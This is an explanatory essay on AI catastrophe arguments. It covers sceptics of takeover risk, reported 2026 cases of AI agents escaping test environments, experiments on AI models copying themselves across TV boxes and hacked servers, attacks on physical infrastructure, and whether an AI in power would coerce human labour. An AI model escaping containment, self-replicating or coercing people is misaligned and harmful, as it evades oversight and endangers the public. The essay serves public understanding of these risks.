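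Raghavan and Schneier propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a person intended. They don't conclude that machines will rule people. They expect laws, unions, courts and public opinion to shape AI as they shaped the tractor and the assembly line, though usually after much preventable damage.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest modern case against the long-run scenario in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity, which transformed the world over several decades while people remained in charge of it.

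Their argument begins by distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do in principle, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A model that writes brilliant legal arguments has no power over a court unless lawyers file them and judges accept them. People owe most of their own power to technology rather than bigger brains, and they can use AI too. An AI system would therefore face people equipped with AI, which is a much less one-sided contest than one against people alone.

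The essay also separates three stages that forecasts often treat as one. In his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan names them as invention (a new method), innovation (the products built on it) and diffusion (their spread through society). A better model can appear in months, but a hospital has to test it, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. The essay examines about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

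Where AI does spread, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on ordinary safety engineering. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. The company can cap each payment at €500, require a person to approve new recipients, and keep records that the agent can't alter. If the agent misunderstands its task, the loss stays small, and nobody has to know what its "real" goals are. They apply the same approach to misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for advertising or fraud, so email filters and bank checks may protect people better than restrictions on the model.

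Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They think it is still uncertain whether this risk exists at all, whereas nuclear war is a known possibility whose likelihood people dispute. They add that a machine that took orders so literally that it caused disasters would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it a large one.

That last argument applies well to a clumsy system but poorly to the kind MIRI fears, which behaves well only because it has no better option yet. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that no one should give such a system unlimited authority, however well it behaves. Their case then depends on companies and governments keeping the limits in place under competitive pressure, and writers on gradual disempowerment doubt that they will.

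Their reasoning is not an argument against regulation, and a review on the legal site Jotwell stresses that it does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. For catastrophic risks, they favour resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from damage, whatever the cause.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun disputes that today's AI is on course to match people. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting text. LeCun thinks a machine must also learn how the physical world behaves, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. He has co-founded a company to build such systems, which gives him expertise and a commercial interest in the answer.

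LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a wish to rule. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued, much as the biologist who questioned Hawking did, that people's drive for dominance came from evolution, which never shaped machines. This is a good answer to Warwick but a weaker one to Omohundro, whose argument that machines would try to preserve themselves doesn't depend on evolution.

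LeCun thinks human-level machines are possible and is trying to build them. If he is right about language models, the danger would come later and from a different kind of system. He proposes to make that system safe by building its objectives and limits into its design, but its designers would still face Wiener's problem of stating a purpose that matches what people want.

### How the sceptics' claims have fared in 2026

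Events in 2026 have challenged one part of the normal-technology view. 4o4 AI's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarises a later clarification by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not while they develop it. In July, however, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company, Hugging Face, and one of the models involved had not yet been released to anyone. A defender of the view could call this a laboratory accident and say that other industries have rules for such accidents. But the claim that society gets its chance to intervene at deployment now needs an exception for tests that can reach the outside world.

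Confidence that companies will use ordinary safety practice has also weakened. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, notes that within a few weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain agents. These organisations had unusual expertise and strong reasons to be careful. Sceptics therefore can't take good containment for granted, though these failures don't show that it is impossible.

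Sceptics have answered that the incident was mainly a security failure. A commentary in CyberScoop (2026) calls AI capability the least useful part of the story. Kudelski Security says the break-in seems at first glance to prove Yudkowsky right but does not, and that much about it was still unknown. The sceptics are right that breaking into a company is a long way from overthrowing humanity. Still, the attacker in this case was software that someone had asked to do something else, which older security practice did not have to plan for.

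The aftermath supported the case for resilience. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face turned to Chinese models to defend itself because the US government had made the developers of leading American models limit their hacking abilities. A restriction meant to make AI safer had handicapped a victim, the kind of result Narayanan and Kapoor fear from policies that rely on keeping capabilities out of people's hands.

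The evidence that AI is being adopted slowly is mixed. In a June article in Schneier's *Essays*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders report that the US government listed 3,611 current or planned uses of AI in April 2026, 70% more than in the last year of the Biden administration. That is fast growth for a government. But the list includes plans as well as working systems, and it counts a tool that summarises documents the same as one that helps decide who receives a benefit. It is a better measure of how widely officials want to use AI than of how much authority they have given it.

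LeCun's doubts about language models have become harder to defend as a reason for calm. Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi, who do not expect AI to end their profession soon, conceded in August that models were producing "stunning" results at the level of PhD researchers. LeCun can answer that mathematics and code are unusually easy to check, and that success there is little evidence of ability in the physical world. His prediction about human-level intelligence remains open. But events in 2026 have weakened the inference from "not human-level" to "not dangerous", because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be as capable as a person at everything.

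Schneier has also changed his emphasis. In 2018 he thought any new security risks from AI would be visible long before they arrived, and quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's joke that merely annoying machines would come before belligerent ones. The agents of 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. Yet in July Schneier responded that attempts to control AI were futile and that governments should concentrate on defence. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), a June essay in the Guardian, he also called for publicly funded models and open-source controls, because companies keep their safety compromises secret.

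*AI as Normal Technology* has attracted many rebuttals. One of them, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that does not make the essay wrong. Its strongest claim still holds, since no incident in 2026 showed an AI system acquiring lasting power over people who were trying to stop it. Critics would reply that people might not recover from the first clear case, and that a record of smaller failures can't rule this out.

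## Whether software outside human control could live in connected devices and act through them

A company can stop an AI system that runs in its own data centre by shutting down the computers. It could not do that if the system had copied itself onto thousands of televisions and cameras in other people's homes. Whether an AI system could run on those devices depends mainly on their memory and speed, and on how good the system is at breaking into them. Whether it could injure anyone depends on what the devices can physically do and on the safety equipment around them.

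Software can misuse a machine without running on it. The controller on a water pump has far too little memory for a language model, but a person or program that can send it commands might be able to flood a building from another country. A device that can hold AI software may also be useless for acting physically. A television box, for example, could hold part of an AI model, but it controls nothing that moves.

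### From Mirai to Kimwolf

Unwanted software has run on household devices for years. In 2016 three young Americans wrote Mirai, a program that scanned the Internet for cameras, video recorders and routers and tried a list of factory passwords on each. Manos Antonakakis, Michael Bailey and other researchers later found that the number of infected devices doubled about every 75 minutes at first, passed 64,000 within 20 hours and peaked at around 600,000. In October 2016, attackers used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, and many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours.

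Kimwolf grew larger, with more than two million devices at its peak. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the security firm Synthient documented it at the start of 2026. Kimwolf exploited cheap, unbranded Android television boxes, some of which left the factory with a debugging connection open to anyone. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that millions of such boxes pass on other people's Internet traffic without their owners knowing. The boxes' makers have little incentive to secure them, for the economic reasons Schneier gives.

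People gave both botnets their orders, but software can keep running for years after its makers lose control of it, even without AI. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, spread to millions of Windows computers. Security companies blocked the addresses from which its makers could send it instructions, yet it was still turning up on more than a million machines three years later. Conficker could only repeat what its makers had written, but a worm that contained an AI model might be able to plan its next attack.

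### Fifteen television boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman studied how close such a worm is to being possible. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough memory can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a worm built on one of these open-weight models could carry the weights with it or download them again from a public site. Centrum.cz lists five steps the worm would have to complete: find a device, gain the right to run programs on it, transfer the weights and supporting software, start the model, and begin again from the new machine.

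Anthropic tested parts of this sequence separately. In one experiment, its researchers ran Gemma 4 26B A4B, a Google model with 26 billion weights, on 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model needs 13 gigabytes of memory even if each weight is compressed to half a byte, and none of the boxes had more than four, so the researchers split the model across all of them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

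At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, takes about 43 minutes. An agent has to write many such passages, because after each command it reads the result and decides what to do next. Anthropic estimates that this model would need 71 to 150 hours to get a copy running on a new set of boxes. Even 71 hours is enough to produce about 100,000 tokens.

A worm would probably do worse in real conditions. The boxes in the experiment shared a local network, which made them faster than 15 boxes in 15 different homes would be. All 15 also had to stay on. If each box had a 98% chance of staying plugged in through a given day, all 15 would get through three days only about 40% of the time. A worm could keep spare copies of each part of the model, but it would then need more boxes for every working copy.

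### Unfamiliar hardware and inherited notes

Another experiment tested whether a small model could install itself on machines that nobody had prepared for it. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights, got a copy of itself running on eight of nine types of hardware, including small Nvidia boards, Apple computers, a gaming PC and expensive data-centre chips.

Mirai could infect only devices whose passwords were on its list. A worm that can work out how to use an unfamiliar machine would have many more possible hosts. But the model in this experiment already had permission to run programs, and gaining that permission is the hard part of an attack. The model could also draw on extensive public documentation, since people install AI models on gaming PCs and Apple computers every day. It would have much less documentation for the controller in an oven.

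Anthropic then let the model leave notes for its successors. According to Centrum.cz, the success rate for setting up a copy rose from 45% without inherited notes to between 61% and 84% with them. A later copy could avoid a mistake that had delayed an earlier one for hours, without anyone rewriting the program.

A worm that passes notes to its copies could meet Warwick's condition for machines to acquire a drive to survive, because copies with better notes would spread further without people choosing between them. So far the notes have only made installation more reliable. Copies could also inherit mistakes through the notes, and nobody has watched such a process run long enough to see whether the improvements or the mistakes would have more effect.

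### Eight simulated devices

The most complete test used eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud service. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had to move from one to the next, transferring files and starting an AI model on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

The result is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers had left the debugging connection open on every device, so GLM-5.2 did not have to break in. This set-up is realistic for some television boxes, which are sold with the connection open, but not for ordinary Android devices, where the owner normally has to turn it on and approve each new computer.

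GLM-5.2 also didn't copy itself onto the devices. It has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on them. A terabyte would fill all the memory of 250 boxes with four gigabytes each, leaving no room for Android. Llama could not have continued the process alone. Of the open-weight models Anthropic tested, only GLM-5.2 could complete the sequence unaided, though Zhou and Freeman say stronger models can too. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they didn't use this option well.

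The chain of copying therefore still depends on a server that somebody can turn off. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

The researchers expect the gap to close quickly. They project that models of up to 30 billion weights would reach GLM-5.2's level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, at the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. This is a date for matching GLM-5.2's ability in a simplified test, and the researchers say only that working replicators "may be possible soon after". The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story, overstates the projection by describing this as the date by which small models would be able to replicate on their own.

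The projection assumes that a model's general score predicts how well it can do this particular task. That is reasonable as a rough guide, because the small models can already do many of the steps and fail mostly when they have to do them in sequence, a weakness that general progress has tended to reduce. But a better 30-billion-weight model would still need about 15 gigabytes of memory, and it would run no faster on a cheap device than today's models of that size.

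### Copying on more powerful computers

Self-replication would be much easier on better machines, and AI models have quickly improved at it. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published 86 replication tasks that covered obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. Five leading models succeeded at many of these steps, but the researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

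A year later, in May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that AI agents had put complete copies of a model on computers they hacked. Palisade, which studies dangerous AI abilities, gave the agents vulnerable web applications to attack. Each agent had to break in by itself and leave behind a working model with instructions to continue. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts. An older and much larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% to 19%, so size was not the main factor. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both were installing Qwen's weights rather than their own.

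The result for the 27-billion-weight model matters most here, since it is about the size that Anthropic's projection covers. It made a working copy of itself, which no small model managed in the October study, and it had to break in as well. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different targets and instructions. Palisade ran the model on an A100, a data-centre chip with at least ten times the memory of one television box, and chose targets with a known kind of weakness. The experiment shows that a model of this size can copy itself on good hardware when there is an easy way in.

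In June, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, described a worm that devises a different attack for each machine. Older worms such as WannaCry relied on particular flaws, so patching those flaws stopped them, but this worm can look for another way in. It spread across a test network of Linux, Windows and IoT machines, using the machines it captured either to run open-weight models or to reach further targets. The researchers kept the network isolated and withheld some details to prevent misuse.

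This division of work makes the television box less important. A captured camera could be used to reach other devices while a gaming PC down the street runs the model. A good gaming PC has enough memory to run a compressed 27-billion-weight model, and runs it hundreds of times faster than 15 cheap boxes would. If AI worms appear in homes, the models will probably run on computers like that, with ovens and fridges used for fairly simple tasks.

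In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that an AI worm in one experiment found a weakness about 80% of the time, then exploited it 53% of the time, then copied itself 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about a 37% chance of a full attack. The researchers had supplied tools that made the copying easier.

A worm can tolerate a failure rate of nearly two-thirds, which would make most software useless, because it can keep attacking other machines. A copy that attacks ten similar machines would produce between three and four new copies on average. Whether the worm spreads depends on how long each copy survives and how many machines it can attack in that time.

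### Whether defenders could keep up

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become two million in 21 doublings, or about nine weeks, assuming that nobody removed any copies and the replicator never ran out of easy targets. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million boxes would take a single agent about 6,300 years, even at 28 hours per box, the fastest set-up time Anthropic estimated for Qwen3.5-9B. That figure makes the danger look more remote than it is, because the copies would work at the same time.

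Past clean-ups give some idea of how fast people might remove such software. NDTV reports that when Internet providers quarantined homes infected with Mirai and notified the customers, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when they did not notify customers. If the removals happened at a steady rate, the number of infections halved about every four days with quarantine and about every week without notification. At those rates, a worm that would otherwise double every five days would die out under quarantine but keep growing without it.

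The calculation is crude. A restart removed Mirai from most devices because it was held only in their working memory, and a worm that saved itself to storage would be harder to remove. Quarantine would also have to happen in most countries. Still, the calculation shows why speed matters so much, since Mirai's early growth, doubling every 75 minutes, would have outpaced either method.

An AI worm would also be easy to notice. It would have to move files of several gigabytes, and a model split between homes would constantly exchange data. Internet providers already look for unusual traffic, and household televisions rarely upload that much. A worm could reduce the traffic by putting the model on only a minority of the captured devices, or by having the model write an ordinary program for the routine work and run again only when that program fails. According to Tom's Hardware, such a hybrid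 would bring some of the advantages while using far fewer resources. It would probably also be harder to notice.

Even a very successful worm on cheap boxes would have little computing power. A botnet the size of Kimwolf, divided into groups of 15 devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-weight model. Anthropic estimates that their combined output would equal that of roughly 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which fit into five standard servers. Each copy would write only 0.39 tokens a second, so the botnet could work on many small problems at once but would be very slow at a long one. According to Centrum.cz, Anthropic compares the scenario to simple organisms or a swarm of fruit flies.

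Such a botnet also could not train a better AI, but could at most steal access to one. Zhou and Freeman warn that slow replicators would be an early sign of faster ones that could break into better-defended machines or steal the keys customers use to access paid AI services. A worm with a stolen key could use a leading model, though the company selling the model could cancel the key.

Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* reports that experts who spoke to Reuters disagreed about how worried to be. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work technically interesting but said that running a model on cheap televisions is not a major threat in itself. He suspected that the company had somewhat exaggerated in presenting the work. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado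 Denver, was more concerned, because a worm that finds its own ways in and needs no central service would be much harder to stop. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the scenario was worth studying but that its probability was unknown.

Martin is right about the boxes, which are the weakest part of the threat. Li's concern doesn't depend on them, and the Palisade and Toronto results support it better than the October study does.

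All of these results come from tests. Anthropic has not demonstrated a replicator spreading between real consumer devices, and the October coverage describes no such worm on the open Internet. For that to happen, someone would also have to release one, or a model would have to start copying itself without instructions. A deliberate release is easy to imagine, given what criminals did with Mirai's code. Some evidence suggests that AI systems can leave the environments where their developers put them. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, which is openly scornful of Anthropic's publicity, recounts the company's claim that a preview of Claude Mythos escaped a restricted test environment and hacked its way onto the Internet. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July when they broke into Hugging Face. Neither case involved a model setting up an independent copy of itself and running on other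 people's machines.

### From a hijacked device to physical harm

The best-documented attack on a power grid took place in western Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Hackers had spent months inside the networks of three electricity companies. That afternoon they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment the operators needed to close the breakers remotely.

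The companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours. A second attack, in December 2016, used software that could operate breakers itself. It cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour before engineers again restored the supply manually.

Neither attack needed AI. An AI model could in principle do the planning that took those hackers months. Its slowness on cheap hardware would matter less than it seems, because a model that takes 43 minutes to write a set of commands can still send them all within a second. But it would have to get from a household device, such as a television, into an electricity company's control network, which is normally separate from the public Internet. In 2015 the hackers got in by tricking company employees, not through household devices.

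Manual operation limited the damage. The breakers had handles and the companies still had people who knew how to use them, so crews could drive to the substations and operate the breakers even if the hackers disabled the remote controls.

Other protection works without anyone being present. A steam boiler has a valve held shut by a spring. If the pressure rises too far, the steam pushes the valve open and escapes, whatever the boiler's software is doing. Many electric heaters contain a fuse that melts when they overheat. Neither the valve nor the fuse has a processor, so a hacker can't reprogram them. Someone who hijacked a million connected heaters could make homes uncomfortably hot and waste a lot of electricity, but the fuses would prevent most of the fires.

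Large factories use separate safety computers for the same purpose. These monitor temperature and pressure and shut the plant down if either becomes dangerous, even when the main controls show normal readings. An attacker who wants to cause an explosion therefore has to defeat both systems.

In 2017 attackers reached the safety computers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them. They made a mistake, and the computers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant. Nobody was hurt. The attackers should never have been able to reach those computers, but the computers were connected to a network that hackers could get into, and a key switch that could have blocked changes was in the wrong position. Without the mistake, the plant might have kept running with its safety system under the attackers' control.

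Cars are a more worrying case, because a driver has only seconds to react. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a laptop miles away to cut the power to the wheels of a Jeep on a motorway. The driver was a journalist who had agreed to the test. Their work led Chrysler to recall vehicles. There is no confirmed case of anyone killing a driver this way. A driver can often still steer and brake by muscle power when the electronics fail, but a fully driverless car might not have a steering wheel.

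Household devices could also do harm in large numbers, even if none is dangerous on its own. In 2018 Saleh Soltan and colleagues at Princeton simulated an attack similar to the thermostat attack that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. In the simulations, a botnet of air conditioners and heaters could cause local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large blackouts by suddenly changing the demand for electricity.

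A year later Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick repeated the simulation on a detailed model of a large North American grid that included its automatic protection. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the current falls. Relays at substations measure this and disconnect some customers so the rest of the grid can keep running. In the new simulations, the attack could still split the grid and leave people without power, but the protection prevented a total blackout in a wide variety of attacks. Both studies used computer models, but the later one is more persuasive because it includes equipment that real grids have.

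These defences were designed mainly for accidents. They work well when one thing fails, or when many things fail in the same simple way. An intelligent attacker would try to cause a combination of failures that nobody had planned for, as the hackers in Saudi Arabia did. Attacks on industrial equipment have been rare partly because few people understand both the software and the machinery. If AI made that knowledge common, there would probably be more attempts. Some plants have safety systems no better separated than the Saudi one. The October study is only weak evidence of this risk, since installing a model on an unfamiliar computer is much easier than working out how to make a refinery explode.

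## Whether machines in power would need human labour

An AI system that had seized control of the world's computers would still need people or robots to keep them running. Its need for forced labour would therefore depend on how much of that work robots could do. If robots could do all of it, the machines would keep running even if everyone were killed.

### What keeps computers running

If everyone stopped working, automatic controls would keep many power stations running for a while. Then fuel deliveries would stop, and nobody would repair the power lines that storms brought down. Data centres have diesel generators, but usually with only enough fuel for a day or two.

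With electricity, the computers themselves would last longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. But software can't repair a broken chip, so without replacements the number of working chips would keep falling.

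Making replacement hardware requires a long supply chain. Chip makers melt silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024 and stopped the mines. Production resumed within weeks because crews cleared roads and restored power.

Much of the knowledge in that chain exists only in people's heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much this matters. Lee, a technology journalist, imagines every chip industry employee disappearing, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra, who works at METR, a group that tests AI models, expects companies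 to train AI on that knowledge because it would be profitable. She adds that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, though nobody has counted. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes, because an AI planning a takeover could control a thousand helpers much more easily than a million.

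### Forecasts of self-sufficiency

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a test for self-sufficiency in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI systems would pass if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to repair their power supply and buildings, mine raw materials, make chips and robots, and find substitutes when something ran out. She thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

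Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Neither forecast comes from a model, so the numbers mostly reflect how each of them sees robots.

Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by poor control software, which AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals after a cut. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week is too expensive to use. He also points to Starship, whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. For most jobs, he expects a cheap specialised machine to do 95% to 99% of the work while a person loads it, moves the parts or fixes it.

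Robot production figures support Cotra's view less than they might seem to. She says factories now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled output annually, after ten years they would be making about 10 million a year and would have built about 20 million in total, near the low end of her estimate of how many people AI needs now. But if each robot wore out after a year, only half of them would still be working, and the comparison assumes that one robot can replace one person. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots.

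The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that Cotra said in March she had underestimated AI capabilities, because predictions she made in January were already starting to come true. This supports her view that the software will arrive soon, but it is much weaker evidence about physical industry, such as motor manufacturing and mining.

Other forecasts cover how fast industry would grow once AI can do all intellectual work. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling about once a year with existing physical technology. The last stage uses tiny machines that might copy themselves in days or weeks, though nobody knows how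 to build them.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar doubling time by a different method. Damon Binder used US government tables from 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another, to calculate how fast the whole system could grow at most if it reinvested its output and could manufacture its own workers. He found that it could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays.

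The early years would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machines that make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years. He assumes no new technology, which makes the estimate cautious in one way. But he also assumes that AI able to do every remote job could run robots well enough to replace people in every industry, which Lee disputes.

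Binder answers that a few jobs robots can't do would hardly slow growth. If people still had to handle one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. This is a good answer about growth, but it tells us little about whether machines could manage without people. Even with machines doing nearly all the work, the larger economy would still need all of its human workers and would stop without them.

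A shortage of robots also wouldn't stop every route to extinction. It gives an AI system a reason to keep people alive only if the system needs to keep running and understands that it depends on human labour. A person who used AI to make a deadly virus might not care what happened to the data centres.

### When masters have used force

If machines took power while they still needed workers, they could pay people to work or force them to. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969; published in a journal in 1970 as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*), the economist Evsey Domar tried to explain why landowners have so often chosen force.

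His main case was Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars and paid its soldiers with land that peasants were supposed to farm for them. But land was plentiful, and peasants kept leaving for newly conquered territory in the east and southeast. Landowners competed for the few who stayed. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and by the mid-seventeenth century they were serfs.

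Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can't all exist together. A peasant who can start his own farm will work for someone else only if he earns at least as much as he would on his own, which leaves nothing for the landowner. If the peasant can't leave, the landowner can take everything above what the peasant needs to survive. When labour becomes very abundant, wages fall until a free worker costs little more than a slave, and owning people becomes pointless.

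A shortage of workers gives landowners a reason to force people to work, but not the power to do it. The American North had plenty of free land but remained a region of family farms. The Black Death left England short of workers in 1348, but serfdom did not return. Domar suggested that English landowners were divided because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. He admitted that his theory could not predict what governments would do.

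*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a mathematical model of an employer who can coerce a worker. The employer spends money on "guns", the paper's term for anything that makes refusal worse, such as guards, confiscated papers or judges who favour the employer. A worker who refuses the job gets what she could earn elsewhere, *u*, minus the harm the employer does to her, *g*. She therefore accepts any terms that leave her better off than *u* − *g*, so a larger *g* lets the employer offer less.

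Scarce labour has two effects in this model. It raises the price of what workers produce, so employers gain more by forcing them to work harder. It also improves workers' alternatives (*u*), because other employers want them, and workers with better alternatives are coerced less. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why, as population fell, serfdom grew in eastern Europe but declined in the west, where serfs could leave for towns.

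Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested whether more land per worker led to more coercion in 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance it did, though the effect weakened as the amount of land rose. Because these villagers were already serfs, the study is better evidence of how severely lords coerced them than of why serfdom began.

None of these economists was writing about machines, so applying their work to an AI ruler is an inference. An AI that took power early would have plenty of factories but too few workers, a shortage much like the one the Russian landowners faced. Binder expects that even a peaceful robot boom might at first draw more people into factories. If many companies and governments were competing for those people, wages should rise. If one AI system controlled every employer, workers would have almost no alternative (*u* would be close to zero), and force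 would be much more attractive to the AI.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that coercion is most common where work takes a lot of effort and little skill, and rarer where it takes care or skills specific to one employer. Repairing a chip-making machine takes care, and a resentful technician could ruin the repair without anyone noticing. But people have been forced to do skilled work, as when Stalin's government made imprisoned engineers design aircraft.

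AI might also make skilled work easier to coerce. Cotra and Lee discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. If the AI supplied the skill, almost anyone could replace a worker who refused, and the camera would show who was working slowly.

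### A worker, a guard and a robot

Some invented numbers show how cheaper robots would change the choice. For simplicity, forced and free workers each produce $120 worth of goods a day. Food and shelter cost $10 and guarding costs $30, so a forced worker costs $40 a day. A free worker wants $70.

Nobody will value a day's human work at more than it costs to have a robot do the same work. As robots get cheaper, that limit falls, and wages fall too because other employers are also switching to robots.

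| Robot's cost for the same work | Value of a day's human work | Free worker's wage | Gain from hiring | Gain from forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $120 | $70 | $50 | $80 |
| $60 | $60 | $35 | $25 | $20 |
| $5 | $5 | $10 | −$5 | −$35 |

When robots are expensive, forced labour is the most profitable option. When robots cost $60, hiring is slightly more profitable, as in Domar's account of abundant labour, because people accept such low wages that guarding them would cost more than it saves. When robots cost $5, feeding a person costs more than their work is worth, so an employer interested only in profit would neither hire nor enslave anyone.

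Robots and cameras could also make guarding cheaper. If guarding cost $5 a day instead of $30, forced labour would cost $15 a day. In the middle row, the gain from forcing would then be $45, well above the gain from hiring. If machines could guard people before they could replace them, slavery would stay profitable for longer, but not permanently unless robots stayed more expensive than food.

Real robots might become that cheap quickly if they worked as well as Binder assumes. He calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Lee thinks repairs would keep the real cost far higher for decades. Which of them is right affects both when machines could do without people and how long people might be worth enslaving.

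### Whether trade would protect people

Some economists rely on comparative advantage to argue that people could keep paid work even if machines were better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a robot can inspect 100 circuit boards or pack 20 boxes, while a person can inspect one board or pack ten boxes. In the time it takes to pack one box, the robot could inspect five boards, while the person could inspect only a tenth of one. The robot's owner does better by keeping the robot on circuit boards and paying the person to pack.

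The economist Noah Smith made this argument about AI in 2024, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He reasoned that computing power will always be limited, so it will make sense to reserve it for its most valuable uses and leave other work to people. The argument is sound as long as machines remain scarce, but an owner who can get another robot for less than a person's food costs will buy the robot.

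Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on. Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that wages could fall below subsistence if machines became plentiful while land and other resources stayed limited. A field might bring in $1,000 a year growing wheat and $10,000 supplying solar power to a data centre. Its owner could lease it and live well, but someone who could only earn money by packing boxes might be unable to afford food. Smith accepts that AI could outbid people for energy, and suggests that governments could limit how much it uses.

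Property therefore protects people better than jobs do, provided somebody enforces property rights. MIRI objects that a much stronger party may seize the field instead of trading for it. Smith's argument and the box-packing example don't address this objection, because both assume that people can refuse an offer and keep what they own. They are fairly good reasons not to expect mass starvation while courts and police still work for people, but little reason to expect people to be safe after a takeover.

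Binder thinks that within a decade or so of full automation, industry could produce enough to give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American. But, like Kulveit and colleagues, he expects people to have less power to insist on this once governments no longer need them.

### Machines that pay, deceive or threaten

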